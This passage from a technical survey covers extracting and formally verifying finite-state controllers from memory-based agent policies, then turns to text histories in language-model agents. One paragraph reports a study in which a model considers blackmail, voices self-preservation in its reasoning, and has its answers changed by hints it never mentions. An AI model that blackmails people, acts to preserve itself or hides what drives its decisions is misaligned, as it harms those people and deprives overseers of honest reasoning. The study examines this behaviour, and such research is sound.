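If someone can run a policy on any history, they can learn a machine from it without looking inside the network. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, do this with a version of L*, a classic algorithm that learns finite automata. It uses output queries, which return the policy's action after a given sequence of observations. It also uses equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed machine matches the policy and return a counterexample if it doesn't.

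L* records the answers in a table with one row per history and one column per continuation. To keep the example small, suppose the corridor can have any number of cells, including none. A dash marks a sequence that can't occur.

| History so far | Next: "left" | Next: "right" | Next: "corridor" | Next: "junction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | forward | forward | – | – |
| "left" | – | – | forward | turn left |
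| "right" | – | – | forward | turn right |
| "left", "corridor" | – | – | forward | turn left |
| "right", "corridor" | – | – | forward | turn right |

Rows with the same entries become one node. The row for "left", "corridor" is identical to the row for "left", so the machine stays in the same node when the agent passes a cell. No entry in the first row conflicts with the other rows, so a final step can merge it with either sign's node, which leaves two nodes.

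With exactly three cells, the junction never comes directly after a sign, so the rows for "left" and "right" would look the same at first. The algorithm would propose a machine that can't distinguish the signs, and the equivalence query would return a run in which the machine turns the wrong way. The algorithm would then add longer continuations to the table, which would separate the two rows.

Bork and colleagues applied the method to policies that a planning program had computed for POMDPs. More than 80% of the resulting controllers had fewer than ten nodes, and more than half had fewer than four. In one case, a policy defined on 4,517 belief states became a controller with 12 nodes. In another, where a robot has to cross a 4 × 4 grid without sensing its position, five nodes are enough to represent the rule "move right three times, then keep moving down".

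The planning program makes exact equivalence queries possible because it provides a finite list of beliefs to check. A neural network has no such list, so a tester can usually only search a sample of histories for counterexamples.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work entirely from samples. One of their methods uses the Alergia algorithm, which arranges recorded histories in a tree and merges two branches if statistical tests find no difference in what the policy does afterwards. This applies the definition of equivalence to data. But Alergia may merge histories with few recorded continuations because there is too little evidence to separate them.

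Their other method trains a new network to imitate the policy with a fixed number of memory nodes, which the user chooses. They designed it to avoid some drawbacks of Koul and colleagues' codes, which don't allow random memory updates and whose number of possible nodes grows exponentially with the number of units. Three nodes were often enough. In a maze task, a three-node controller had an expected return of 8.54, compared with 8.86 for the original network and 8.52 for an Alergia controller with 20 nodes on average.

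### Policies trained with discrete memory

Another option is to train the policy with a small discrete memory from the start. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) trains controllers by gradient descent, which finds a local optimum but not necessarily the best controller. Saulières also describes a method in which a student learns a state machine from a teacher. Each state has its own sub-policy, and people can easily interpret and change the machine.

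Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, trained a network that chooses both an action and a discrete memory value y at each step:

π(aₜ | oₜ, yₜ) × ξ(yₜ | oₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

They tested it on a task much like the corridor, called Heaven/Hell. At the start, the agent observes which of two ends has a reward and which has a penalty, and it must remember this until the path divides. The agent observes its own position throughout, and its memory has two values.

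Nishimori and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs and drew the policy as a graph, with a node for each pair of observation and memory value that occurred and arrows for the transitions between pairs. The graph showed one memory value for each position of the reward, and a separate path to each end. Without the memory values, the two paths would have met where the route divides. The graph also showed that the agent wasted one step at the start when the reward was on the right.

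They also trained an agent with ten memory values on the Tiger problem, in which each noise came from the wrong side with probability 0.15. According to its graph, the agent opens the opposite door after hearing the tiger on the same side at least twice in a row. Starting from even odds, two noises from the left make the tiger 97% likely to be there. If a noise from the right came before them, the probability is only 85%. The rule "twice in a row" treats both cases alike, so it is simpler than tracking an exact belief.

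These were small tasks, and Nishimori and colleagues expect difficulty if the hidden state is continuous or has many dimensions. Koul and colleagues found that training with discrete memory from scratch was much harder than converting a trained network, and they could not get good results on Atari by training from scratch.

### Decision trees inside the nodes

A controller with few nodes can still be hard to read. Each node needs an action for every observation, as well as a rule for choosing the next node. In one problem that Azeem and colleagues studied, the controller had a single node, but its action table had 4,896 rows.

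Decision trees replace both tables in every node. The algorithm picks the question about the observation, such as "can the agent go down?", that best separates the different outputs. It then repeats this on the rows for each answer until all the rows in a group have the same output, so the trees reproduce the tables exactly. Using separate trees for each node also avoids the single tree's failure in the corridor, because the node already records the sign.

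Their first example is a maze in which a mouse has to find cheese and avoid traps. The mouse sees only the walls around it, so several places look the same, and a colour stands for each view. The controller has two nodes:

- In the first, the mouse goes up on blue and left on yellow or cyan. When it sees green or white, it switches to the second node.
- In the second, it goes right on green or yellow, and down on white or blue.

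On blue, the mouse therefore goes up before the switch and down after it. Whether the mouse can go up makes no difference, because no tree tests for it.

The table compares sizes for four larger problems.

| Problem | Memory nodes | Action tables (rows) | Action trees (nodes) | Next-node tables (rows) | Next-node trees (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
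| Refuel, 6 × 6 grid | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| Avoid, 6 × 6 grid | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 grid | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |

Across the eleven problems in this set, the action trees were smaller than the action tables by an average factor of 1.7, and the next-node trees were smaller than the next-node tables by an average factor of 13.5. The next-node tables shrink more because they list pairs of observations, the current one and the next, and many of these pairs have the same effect. But some trees are still far too large to read, and the action trees for Rocks are larger than the tables.

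### From readable rules to an explanation

In the Refuel problem, a rover has to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite corner without running out of fuel. It starts with 8 units, uses one per move, and sometimes slips and travels two squares instead of one. It can refuel at its starting corner and at a second station two squares south and two east of the start.

The trees for the first node give a short list of rules. The rover moves south, then east, then north until it reaches a wall, then west until it reaches a wall. It refuels whenever it can, and it switches to the next node after refuelling at the second station.

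Azeem and colleagues found that such rules were easy to put into English but did not on their own make the behaviour understandable. A person still had to notice that the rover was going in circles. This was visible in the trees but not in the original tables, which had hundreds of rows.

Even the description "going in circles" doesn't explain why the rover circles, because the reason is in the environment. If the rover slips on both of its first two moves, it lands on the second station. Otherwise it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again, and a full circle never takes more fuel than it has. The controller contains no information about slipping, so a reader could study every tree and still not understand the purpose of the circles.

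In the Obstacle problem, a robot doesn't know which of four places it started from and senses only obstacles and the exit. It moves one step south, three west and three south, then goes east until it reaches the exit. Each node contains a single action, so the nodes only count steps. A person again has to work out that this route is safe from all four starting places.

The third case study, a policy for treating heart disease, was harder to explain. Its four-node controller starts with an electrocardiogram and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes choose randomly between treatments, because the planning program had stopped its analysis there and used a rough policy for the rest. Azeem and colleagues conclude that explaining such a policy takes a human expert as well as the trees. They judged all of these explanations themselves, without testing whether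 other readers understood the policies better.

### How faithful is the machine, and on which histories?

An extracted machine explains the original agent only if the two behave alike. The most direct test is to give both the same histories and measure the distance D between their action probabilities. The machine has to update its own memory throughout each run, because resetting it to match the network at every step would prevent errors from accumulating and so hide them from the test. A machine with a 0.1% chance per step of entering the wrong node, and no way to recover, would be in the wrong node after 500 steps in 39% of runs.

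Comparing scores is easier but less informative, because two agents that pass a pillar on different sides can have the same score. Hudák and colleagues measure how much of the original network's expected return the controller retains. In a task with about 314,000 states, the network reached its goal with probability 0.85, and a three-node controller reached it with probability 0.84.

A machine can even score higher than the original policy because it is unfaithful to it, but then it doesn't explain that policy. In some of Bork and colleagues' problems, the planning program had left the policy unspecified after long histories and relied on a rough substitute there. In one grid problem, an exact copy of the program's result reached the goal with probability 0.75. When the researchers filled the gaps by imitating actions from elsewhere in the controller, the probability rose to 0.90.

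When a machine does worse than the network, the cause may be poor training or too little memory. Hudák and colleagues tested which it was in a task where the gap was large. They trained the same imitating network without restricting it to discrete nodes, and it performed as well as the original, so the discrete memory was responsible for the gap.

The choice of test histories matters as much as the measure. Suppose the corridor agent always turns right after bumping into a wall, but never bumps into one in the recorded runs. A machine with only the states L and R would agree with the agent at every recorded step, but after a "left" sign and a bump it would turn left where the agent turns right. If a test finds no disagreement in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such runs contain one, or 1% when n is 300. But this bound applies only to runs that arise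 in the same way as those in the test.

Koul and colleagues tried to cover more situations by adding random actions to the runs on which they trained their autoencoders. Their Breakout machine still failed after clearing the first board, because it did not press the button that starts the next one. This button press is rare in the original network's runs, so the machine's average agreement with the network would hardly reveal the problem.

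A better test therefore combines several kinds of history:

- ordinary runs of the original agent
- runs of the extracted machine, which show where its own mistakes lead
- runs with random actions or unusual observations
- rare situations that a tester constructs on purpose

Arithmetic shows why constructed cases are useful. When we add two binary numbers, a carry passes through a position if the two digits there differ, which happens half the time for random digits. At any given place, a carry therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing through 20 positions in a row. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, note that an earlier network called the Neural GPU did well on long random numbers but failed on some with long carries. They therefore test their own controllers on random pairs and on every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit,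 and require every action to match. They also extract finite machines from these controllers and prove the machines correct for inputs of any length, which no set of test histories could establish.

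## Can a policy with memory be verified?

Verifying a policy means proving that every run possible in a model of the agent and its environment meets a requirement, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone tried. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), verification either shows that all runs meet the requirement or produces counterexamples, which are runs that don't.

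The requirement has to be precise enough for a program to check. "Reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95 and never enters a trap" becomes two conditions:

P(eventually at the goal) ≥ 0.95

P(eventually in a trap) = 0

Such conditions are usually written in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". For example, one can use "until" to require an agent to avoid all obstacles until it reaches its target.

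### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once we fix a Markovian policy, no choices remain open, and the runs form a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities:

T(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

A program called a model checker analyses this chain. To find the probability x(s) of reaching the goal from state s, it solves one linear equation per state,

x(s) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s) x(s′)

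with x = 1 at the goal and x = 0 wherever the goal is out of reach.

Suppose the key-and-door agent goes left from the middle with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Let y be its chance of success from the middle with the key, and x its chance without the key. With the key, going left brings it back to the middle and going right opens the door, so y = 0.9y + 0.1, which gives y = 1. Without the key, going left gets it the key and going right fails, so x = 0.9y + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

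With a finite-state controller, the chain runs over pairs of state and memory node. In the form that Hudák and colleagues use, its transition probabilities are

T(s′, m′ | s, m) = η(m′ | m, o) × Σₐ π(a | o, m) P(s′ | s, a)

where o is the observation in state s, and η(m′ | m, o) is the probability that the controller moves from node m to node m′. The model checker then works as before, with one equation per pair.

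An environment with |S| states and a controller with |N| nodes give at most |S| × |N| state-node pairs. The corridor has 11 states, including the end state, so a two-node controller gives at most 22. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) model an agent crossing a 4 × 4 grid with fixed and moving obstacles. Their model had 13,373 states with two memory nodes, 26,741 with four and 53,477 with eight. This growth is manageable because checking a given controller takes polynomial time and existing tools can handle billions of states.

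The raw memory of a recurrent network with 128 units, each stored as a 32-bit number, can take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ values, or about 10¹²³³, so nobody can list every pair of environment state and memory value.

### A memory that sometimes flips

Suppose the corridor agent's memory switches from L to R, or from R to L, with probability 0.02 in each of the three cells. We require the agent to turn correctly in at least 95% of runs.

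Let c be the probability that the memory matches the sign. After one more cell, this probability is

0.98c + 0.02(1 − c) = 0.02 + 0.96c

so its distance from ½ shrinks by a factor of 0.96. It starts at 1, and after three cells it is

(1 + 0.96³) / 2 ≈ 0.942

The agent fails the requirement, even though each cell preserves the memory with 98% probability. With two cells it would be right in 96.1% of runs, which is enough to pass, but with 100 cells it would be right in 50.8%, barely better than chance.

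A single bad run doesn't disprove a requirement of this kind, because the requirement allows 5% of runs to fail. The counterexample has to be a set of bad runs whose total probability exceeds 5%. A run in which the memory flips in one particular cell and nowhere else has a probability of 0.98² × 0.02 ≈ 1.92%. Two of these cases add up to 3.84%, which is still allowed, but all three add up to 5.76%. (Two flips cancel out, and three flips are too rare to matter.)

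Testing could easily miss this failure. In a test of 200 runs, the agent would succeed about 188 times on average, but in more than a third of such tests it would succeed at least 190 times and appear to pass.

However, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress, a formal guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. If an engineer estimated the flip probability at 0.015 instead of 0.02, the model checker would report a success rate of 95.6% and the agent would pass.

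### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A general policy can use its complete history, in which case the chain may have infinitely many pairs. For some requirements, no algorithm can then give the right answer in every case.

No algorithm can always tell whether an agent whose policy has unlimited memory will ever enter a trap. Suppose the memory holds two whole numbers of unlimited size, and the policy can add 1 to either number, subtract 1 from it and test whether it is zero. This is enough to run any computer program, though very slowly. The agent could walk in circles while the program runs and step into a trap if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent ever enters the trap could also tell whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

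*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that, for neural agents with memory, an algorithm can always decide requirements about a fixed number of steps, but requirements without a time limit are undecidable in general. Undecidability means only that no single method works for all policies, so any particular policy may still be easy to verify.

Finding a good policy is harder than checking one. Whether any policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95 is undecidable for POMDPs in general, and Azeem and colleagues note that the best policy may need infinite memory. Restricting the search to memoryless policies helps only partly, because finding the best one is still NP-hard, according to Carr and colleagues. Most methods therefore obtain a candidate policy another way, such as by training a network, and then verify a finite version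 of it.

### Checking an extracted controller

The 2019 method of Carr and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. **Train.** Generate runs with a policy that sees the full state, and train a recurrent network to predict its actions from the observations.
2. **Extract.** Ask the network for its action probabilities at every combination of observation and memory node, and write them into a controller.
3. **Check.** Build the chain over pairs and run a model checker on it.
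4. **Repair.** If the controller fails, find the decisions that can lead to critical states, adjust their probabilities, generate new runs from those states and retrain the network.

In this version, people designed the memory updates by hand. For example, the controller could move to a new node whenever an observation repeated.

On the 4 × 4 grid, an established planning tool took 1,035 seconds to find a policy that succeeded with probability 0.93. The new method reached 0.92 in 59 seconds with a four-node controller, and 0.82 with a memoryless policy. The planning tool ran out of computer memory on a 5 × 5 grid, while the new method still produced results on a 30 × 30 grid with about 4 million states, though only for a memoryless policy. Giving the policy more memory did not always help, as the success probability on a 10 × 10 grid was 0.85 with four nodes and 0.81 with eight.

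The method did worse on a task where the agent has to inspect rocks to learn which are valuable. Its training runs never included inspecting a rock, presumably because a policy that sees the full state has no reason to inspect anything. A network trained on such runs can't learn to gather information.

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) replaced the hand-designed memory with nodes extracted from the network itself, using a modified version of Koul and colleagues' codes. They also added a rule for what to do after a failure, based on the entropy of the controller's action probabilities at the critical pairs. High entropy means the controller chooses almost at random there, so the network needs more training. Low entropy means it consistently chooses wrong actions, so it probably needs more memory.

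In one example, an agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.9, but three of the states look alike to it. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability ⅓. The model checker identifies two critical pairs, where the entropy is 0 because the controller never varies its action. The procedure therefore adds a second node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

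The table compares the two methods by the expected cost of reaching a goal, so lower numbers are better. The last column comes from a planner that finds nearly optimal policies.

| Task | Hand-designed memory | Extracted memory | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, size 5 | 14.40 (6 nodes) | 13.29 (3 nodes) | 12.04 |
| Maze, size 10 | 100.21 (11 nodes) | 23.02 (5 nodes) | out of memory |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 6.62 (4 nodes) | 5.91 (9 nodes) | 5.42 |
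| Grid, 25 × 25 | 531.05 (24 nodes) | 35.32 (16 nodes) | out of memory |

Extracted memory was much better on the large tasks. The 2020 paper describes its results as within 2% of the optimum. That is about right for the smallest tasks, but the costs for the size-5 maze and the 5 × 5 grid are 10% and 9% above the planner's.

Hudák and colleagues' 2026 method follows the same plan but trains the network by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In their largest single problem, a drone task with 520,000 states, a three-node controller reached the goal with a verified probability of 0.58. A leading planner reached 0.40 in 30 minutes, about as long as the new method took to train the network and extract the controller. But the planner did better on a smaller problem with 11,000 states, where it could fully exploit the model.

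They also verified controllers against whole families of environments, which partly addresses the worry that the model is wrong. One drone task had 3,200 variants with up to 44,000 states each, and they used a model checker to find the variant in which the controller did worst. The controllers typically achieved 0.59 in that variant, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. The guarantee holds for every variant in the family, but not for a drone whose behaviour matches none of them.

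### The proof covers the machine, not the network

All of these proofs concern the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the guarantees do not directly carry over to the network it came from. Developers who deploy the network are therefore running an agent they have not verified.

The simplest solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network, though this may reduce performance. In Hudák and colleagues' large drone task, the network's success probability was 0.61, estimated by averaging over simulated runs. The controller's was slightly lower at 0.58, but that figure is exact for the model.

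A proof about the controller can also apply approximately to the network if the two are close enough. Suppose the distance D between their action probabilities is at most ε after every possible history. At each step, the two agents can then be made to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε, so the probability that they differ at any point in K steps is at most Kε. The probability of any event in those K steps therefore differs between the two agents by at most Kε.

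For example, if the controller reaches the goal within 20 steps with probability 0.99, and ε is 0.001, the network does so with probability at least 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. With 500 steps instead of 20 and the other numbers unchanged, the lower bound falls to 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49.

But tests on sampled histories can't establish a bound for every possible history. That requires a proof about the network itself.

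### Unrolling the network

In 2019, Akintunde and co-authors introduced a direct method for verifying recurrent agents. It makes one copy of the network for each time step and passes each copy's memory to the next. The result is a network without memory that takes the whole sequence of observations at once, so existing tools for such networks can verify it.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) explains why unrolling a recurrent network into one without memory works only for small networks and short runs. Unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1) × n nodes, so 128 units and 100 steps require 12,672 additional nodes. Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Many networks use ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which either passes its input on or outputs 0. In the worst case, a solver has to consider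 both possibilities at every node, which means 32 combinations for 5 nodes and about a million for 20.

The result also holds only for the chosen number of steps, and a proof for a corridor with three cells does not apply to one with four.

### Bounding the memory with an invariant

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by using an invariant, a statement about the memory that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Their example is a network with one memory unit v, which starts at 0 and changes by

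vₜ = max(0, vₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Each input xₜ lies between −3 and 3, and the task is to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the memory at the start of step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true at step 1, where the memory is 0. If it is true at step t, the next input adds at most 3, so the memory at the start of step t + 1 is at most 3t. Therefore, v is at most 15 after five steps.

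To automate this argument, the method replaces the memory with an ordinary input that can take any value the invariant allows. A solver then needs to check only one copy of the network. If it finds no violation, the requirement is proved. Any violation it finds may be false, because the invariant can allow memory values that never occur. For example, "at most 4(t − 1)" is also a valid invariant but allows the memory to be 16 at the beginning of step 5, so it can't prove that v stays below 16. The method then has to look for a tighter invariant.

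An invariant can also cover runs of any length. Suppose a corridor agent sets its memory to 1 after "left" and to −1 after "right", and turns left at the end if the memory is positive. In each cell it doubles the memory, camera noise shifts the result by up to 0.3 in either direction, and the agent clips it to between −1 and 1. After "left", the memory is always at least 0.5, because doubling 0.5 and subtracting 0.3 still leaves 0.7. The same argument works for "right" with the signs reversed, so the agent turns correctly however long the corridor is. This proof applies to the network itself rather than to a machine extracted from it.

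Jacoby and colleagues tested their method on speaker-recognition networks, where it was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling. Those networks don't act in an environment. A proof about an agent has to include the environment, because each action affects the next observation.

Hosseini and colleagues include both. They combine unrolling, invariants and a search for "lassos", which are runs that return to an earlier combination of environment state and memory and can then repeat forever. A lasso is a finite counterexample to a requirement such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". To speed up the calculations, they first compute rough upper and lower bounds for every quantity, which rule out some cases before they use an exact solver. On requirements with a time limit, this was up to ten times faster than the best earlier method.

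Their environments specify which next states are possible, but not how likely each one is. The method can therefore prove that something always happens, but not that it happens with probability at least 0.95. If we treated the memory flips in the corridor as possible without giving them a probability, the requirement "always turns correctly" would fail whether flips happened in 2% of cells or in one in a billion.

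### Estimating how often a network fails

Rough bounds can also cause false alarms by allowing impossible memory states. Suppose an agent has two memory units that are both 1 after "left" and both −1 after "right". If we record only that each unit lies between −1 and 1, we also allow the combination (1, −1). Verification may then report a wrong turn in that state, even though the agent never reaches it.

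Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to exclude infeasible memory states. They record which memory states occur in each environment state during training, and train a classifier to recognise the feasible ones. They then draw random memory states, discard those the classifier rejects, and measure how often the agent would take an undesired action from the rest.

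The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, one needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.02 and a δ of 0.0005 require about 10,400 samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures.

The table shows results for agents that have to avoid obstacles on a grid. The exact method uses the same classifier but calculates the share of violations instead of estimating it from samples. The sampling estimates are given with 99% confidence margins.

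| Grid | Memory units | Exact method | Time | Sampling estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% | 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 0.03 s |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 0.02 s |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | – | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 0.02 s |

The exact method failed with only 12 memory units, while the Doom agents have 128 or 512. On the smallest grid, sampling gave a violation rate of 24% without the classifier and 1.4% with it, so most of the apparent violations came from impossible memory states.

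The method counts all feasible memory states equally, even if some arise in almost every run and others almost never, so these percentages are not the share of real runs that end in a collision. The classifier also learns what is feasible from training runs, so it may reject a memory state that arises only in unusual conditions. On the largest grid, the margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the true figure could be from 0 to 3.4%.

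### Language models that see only the current state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply model checking to language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their tool starts in the initial state, describes that state in a prompt, asks the model what to do and converts the answer into an action. It then adds every state the action can lead to and repeats the process for each new state until no more appear. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, which a model checker analyses. The language model can have any size or design, because the tool uses only its answers.

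The researchers tested five small open models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. Four of the models fell into a hole with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. Newer and larger models might do much better, so the results mainly show that the method works.

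The fifth model, Mistral, never fell into a hole. But its chain had only four states, and even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells, so it never reached the goal either. Four states would fit an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row. An agent can satisfy "never falls into the water" without reaching the goal, so a safety requirement should be paired with a requirement to reach it.

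Verification was slow because the language model had to answer a prompt for every state. With one model that reasons at length before answering, a chain of 17 states took over four hours.

The tool relies on two restrictions. First, the random seed is fixed. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, but with a fixed seed the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The proof therefore covers only one version of the agent, with a specific seed, prompt wording and program for interpreting the model's answers.

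The second is that the prompt contains only the current state, so one question per state is enough. If the prompt also contained the earlier moves, every history would need its own question. A move in Frozen Lake can have three outcomes, so 20 moves can produce up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) histories. Asking about all of them would take 110 years at one second per answer, even though the lake has only 17 states. The method therefore leaves out agents that keep a record of their conversation or earlier actions, as most language-model agents do.

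## What changes when the history is text, as with language-model agents?

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it asks for and records the results. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, but its transcript grows. The transcript contains the instructions, the agent's earlier actions, the tool results and often the model's own reasoning. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), the agent draws each action from probabilities that depend on the task description x and the trajectory so far, which we can write as

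aₜ ~ π(· | x, hₜ)

Suppose two coding agents with the same policy have identical files and the same failing test. One agent's transcript records that it updated a library, saw the test fail again and undid the change. That agent will probably try something else, while the other may start by updating the library. The policy is therefore non-Markovian relative to the files.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Agent Identity Evals* that a language model keeps no internal state between calls, so they define the agent's state as its text record plus any data the scaffold manages. The policy is Markovian again relative to the complete prompt.

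The scaffold is part of the policy because it determines how much of the transcript the model receives. In a text version of the corridor, the first message could be "The sign reads left". A scaffold that keeps only the last few messages would lose this, and so would a summary such as "walked down a corridor". But if the agent had written "turn left" in a file, it could still look up the direction. The file is part of the environment, like the wall that the agent follows in the wide corridor.

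### Reading, editing and replaying a transcript

Anyone can read a language-model agent's transcript, whereas researchers have to train probes to find out what a recurrent network remembers. Reading the transcript also narrows down the possible explanations for the agent's next action, since an event that left no trace in the prompt or the environment can't affect it.

A text history is also easy to edit. To test whether the sign matters, we can replace "left" with "right" in the first message and sample the model's next action many times. We can also restart the agent from any step by giving it the transcript up to that step. If the agent uses tools, we also have to restore its files, databases and web pages to their state at that step, or the transcript will describe a situation that no longer exists.

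The saved log may also differ from what the model received. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models that write out their reasoning before each answer but do not receive the reasoning from earlier turns. The full log of such a model includes text that the model could no longer use, so a tester needs the exact prompts as well as the log.

### Which part of the text did the agent use?

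A readable history doesn't show which parts of it affected an action. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a short list of labelled facts instead of its transcript, then hid one group of facts at a time. In one household task, the agent had to clean an object and put it in a particular place. The agent's reasoning never named the entries that recorded which objects were already clean. But when the researchers hid those entries, success fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

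Facts about the target and goal made up 23% of all the facts the agent mentioned in household tasks, but hiding them had no measurable effect. The task description also stated the goal, so the agent still had the information. How often an agent mentions a fact is therefore a poor measure of how much the fact matters.

The reasons an agent gives can mislead in the same way. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) studies scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail. The model's reasoning sometimes included sentences about preserving itself, which look like a motive. The researchers generated the rest of the text many times, with and without such content, and found that this content had little effect on the decision. In other tests, hints changed the model's answer although its reasoning never mentioned them. The hints gradually influenced the reasoning, and their influence persisted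 after the researchers removed them.

The reasoning text as a whole can still have a large effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that led to a different action. In 396 such pairs, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning it received. The prompt's original action averaged 0.13 to 0.17. The prompt stayed the same, so the reasoning must have caused the shift. But these combinations would not occur in a normal run, and the result doesn't show which sentences were responsible.

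### Do earlier mistakes lead to later ones?

A mistake can lead to further mistakes because it stays in the transcript or because it leaves the agent in a harder situation. To isolate the effect of the transcript, an experiment has to change the transcript while keeping the situation the same.

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each word. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If a model had a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistake would fall below half after

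ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 turns

Qwen3-32B, an open model that was almost always right in the first turn, fell below half within 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the transcript with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The task and the number of turns stayed the same, so the effect came from the content of the transcript.

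Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse as errors were added. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern in its text, or earlier turns may influence the model less because its reasoning from them is no longer in its context. The effect may therefore be weaker in agents that reason before each action.

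Adding text to a transcript also makes it longer, and length alone can reduce accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) therefore compares each added block with an irrelevant one. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing answers instead of adding them.

Splitting a request over several messages can be enough to make a language model perform worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits each of 31 instructions into two to eight parts, and a simulated user reveals at most one part per turn. Both models in this test became slightly less capable and much less consistent, even with only two parts. The model eventually has the same information as with a single message, but in a different order, and the transcript also contains the model's own early replies. The comparison therefore shows that the form of the transcript affects performance, but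 not that the model's earlier mistakes cause the decline.

#### Steps off the usual path

In *Capable but Unreliable* (February 2026), Lee analysed about 7,000 recorded runs in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. Lee counted a tool as part of a task's usual path if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families.

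A tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off this path if the previous call was also off it, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. This estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and accounts for some runs leaving the path more often than others. If the baseline is the chance after a call on the path, the chance after a call off the path is about 41%. An average detour would then last 1/(1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7 calls, compared with 1.2 if calls were independent, so most detours would still be short.

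Lee analysed the pairs in 515 combinations of model and task where some of the three attempts succeeded and others failed. Attempts in each combination share a model and a starting situation, but their later situations can differ. A call to an unusual tool may open a different program or return an error, and the next call may be a sensible response to the new situation. Lee also reports that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors. If the tool was off the path, the retry would be too, which could account for part of the 22.7 points.

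We can't tell from the data how much of the effect comes from the transcript. Lee proposes testing this directly by copying a run at the point where it starts to drift, letting one copy continue and putting the other back on the usual path.

#### Errors that return from stored records

Some agents also keep records from one task to the next, so their history covers the whole series of tasks even though each task starts with a new transcript. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error could survive in such records. An agent stores a faulty rule and follows it in a later task. The record of that task then contains the faulty actions, and the agent may derive the same rule from them again, even if someone has deleted the original.

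They compared several ways of storing experience, using three models and three sets of tasks, and ran each combination three times. The models' weights never changed. The table gives the success rate on tasks new to the agents, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
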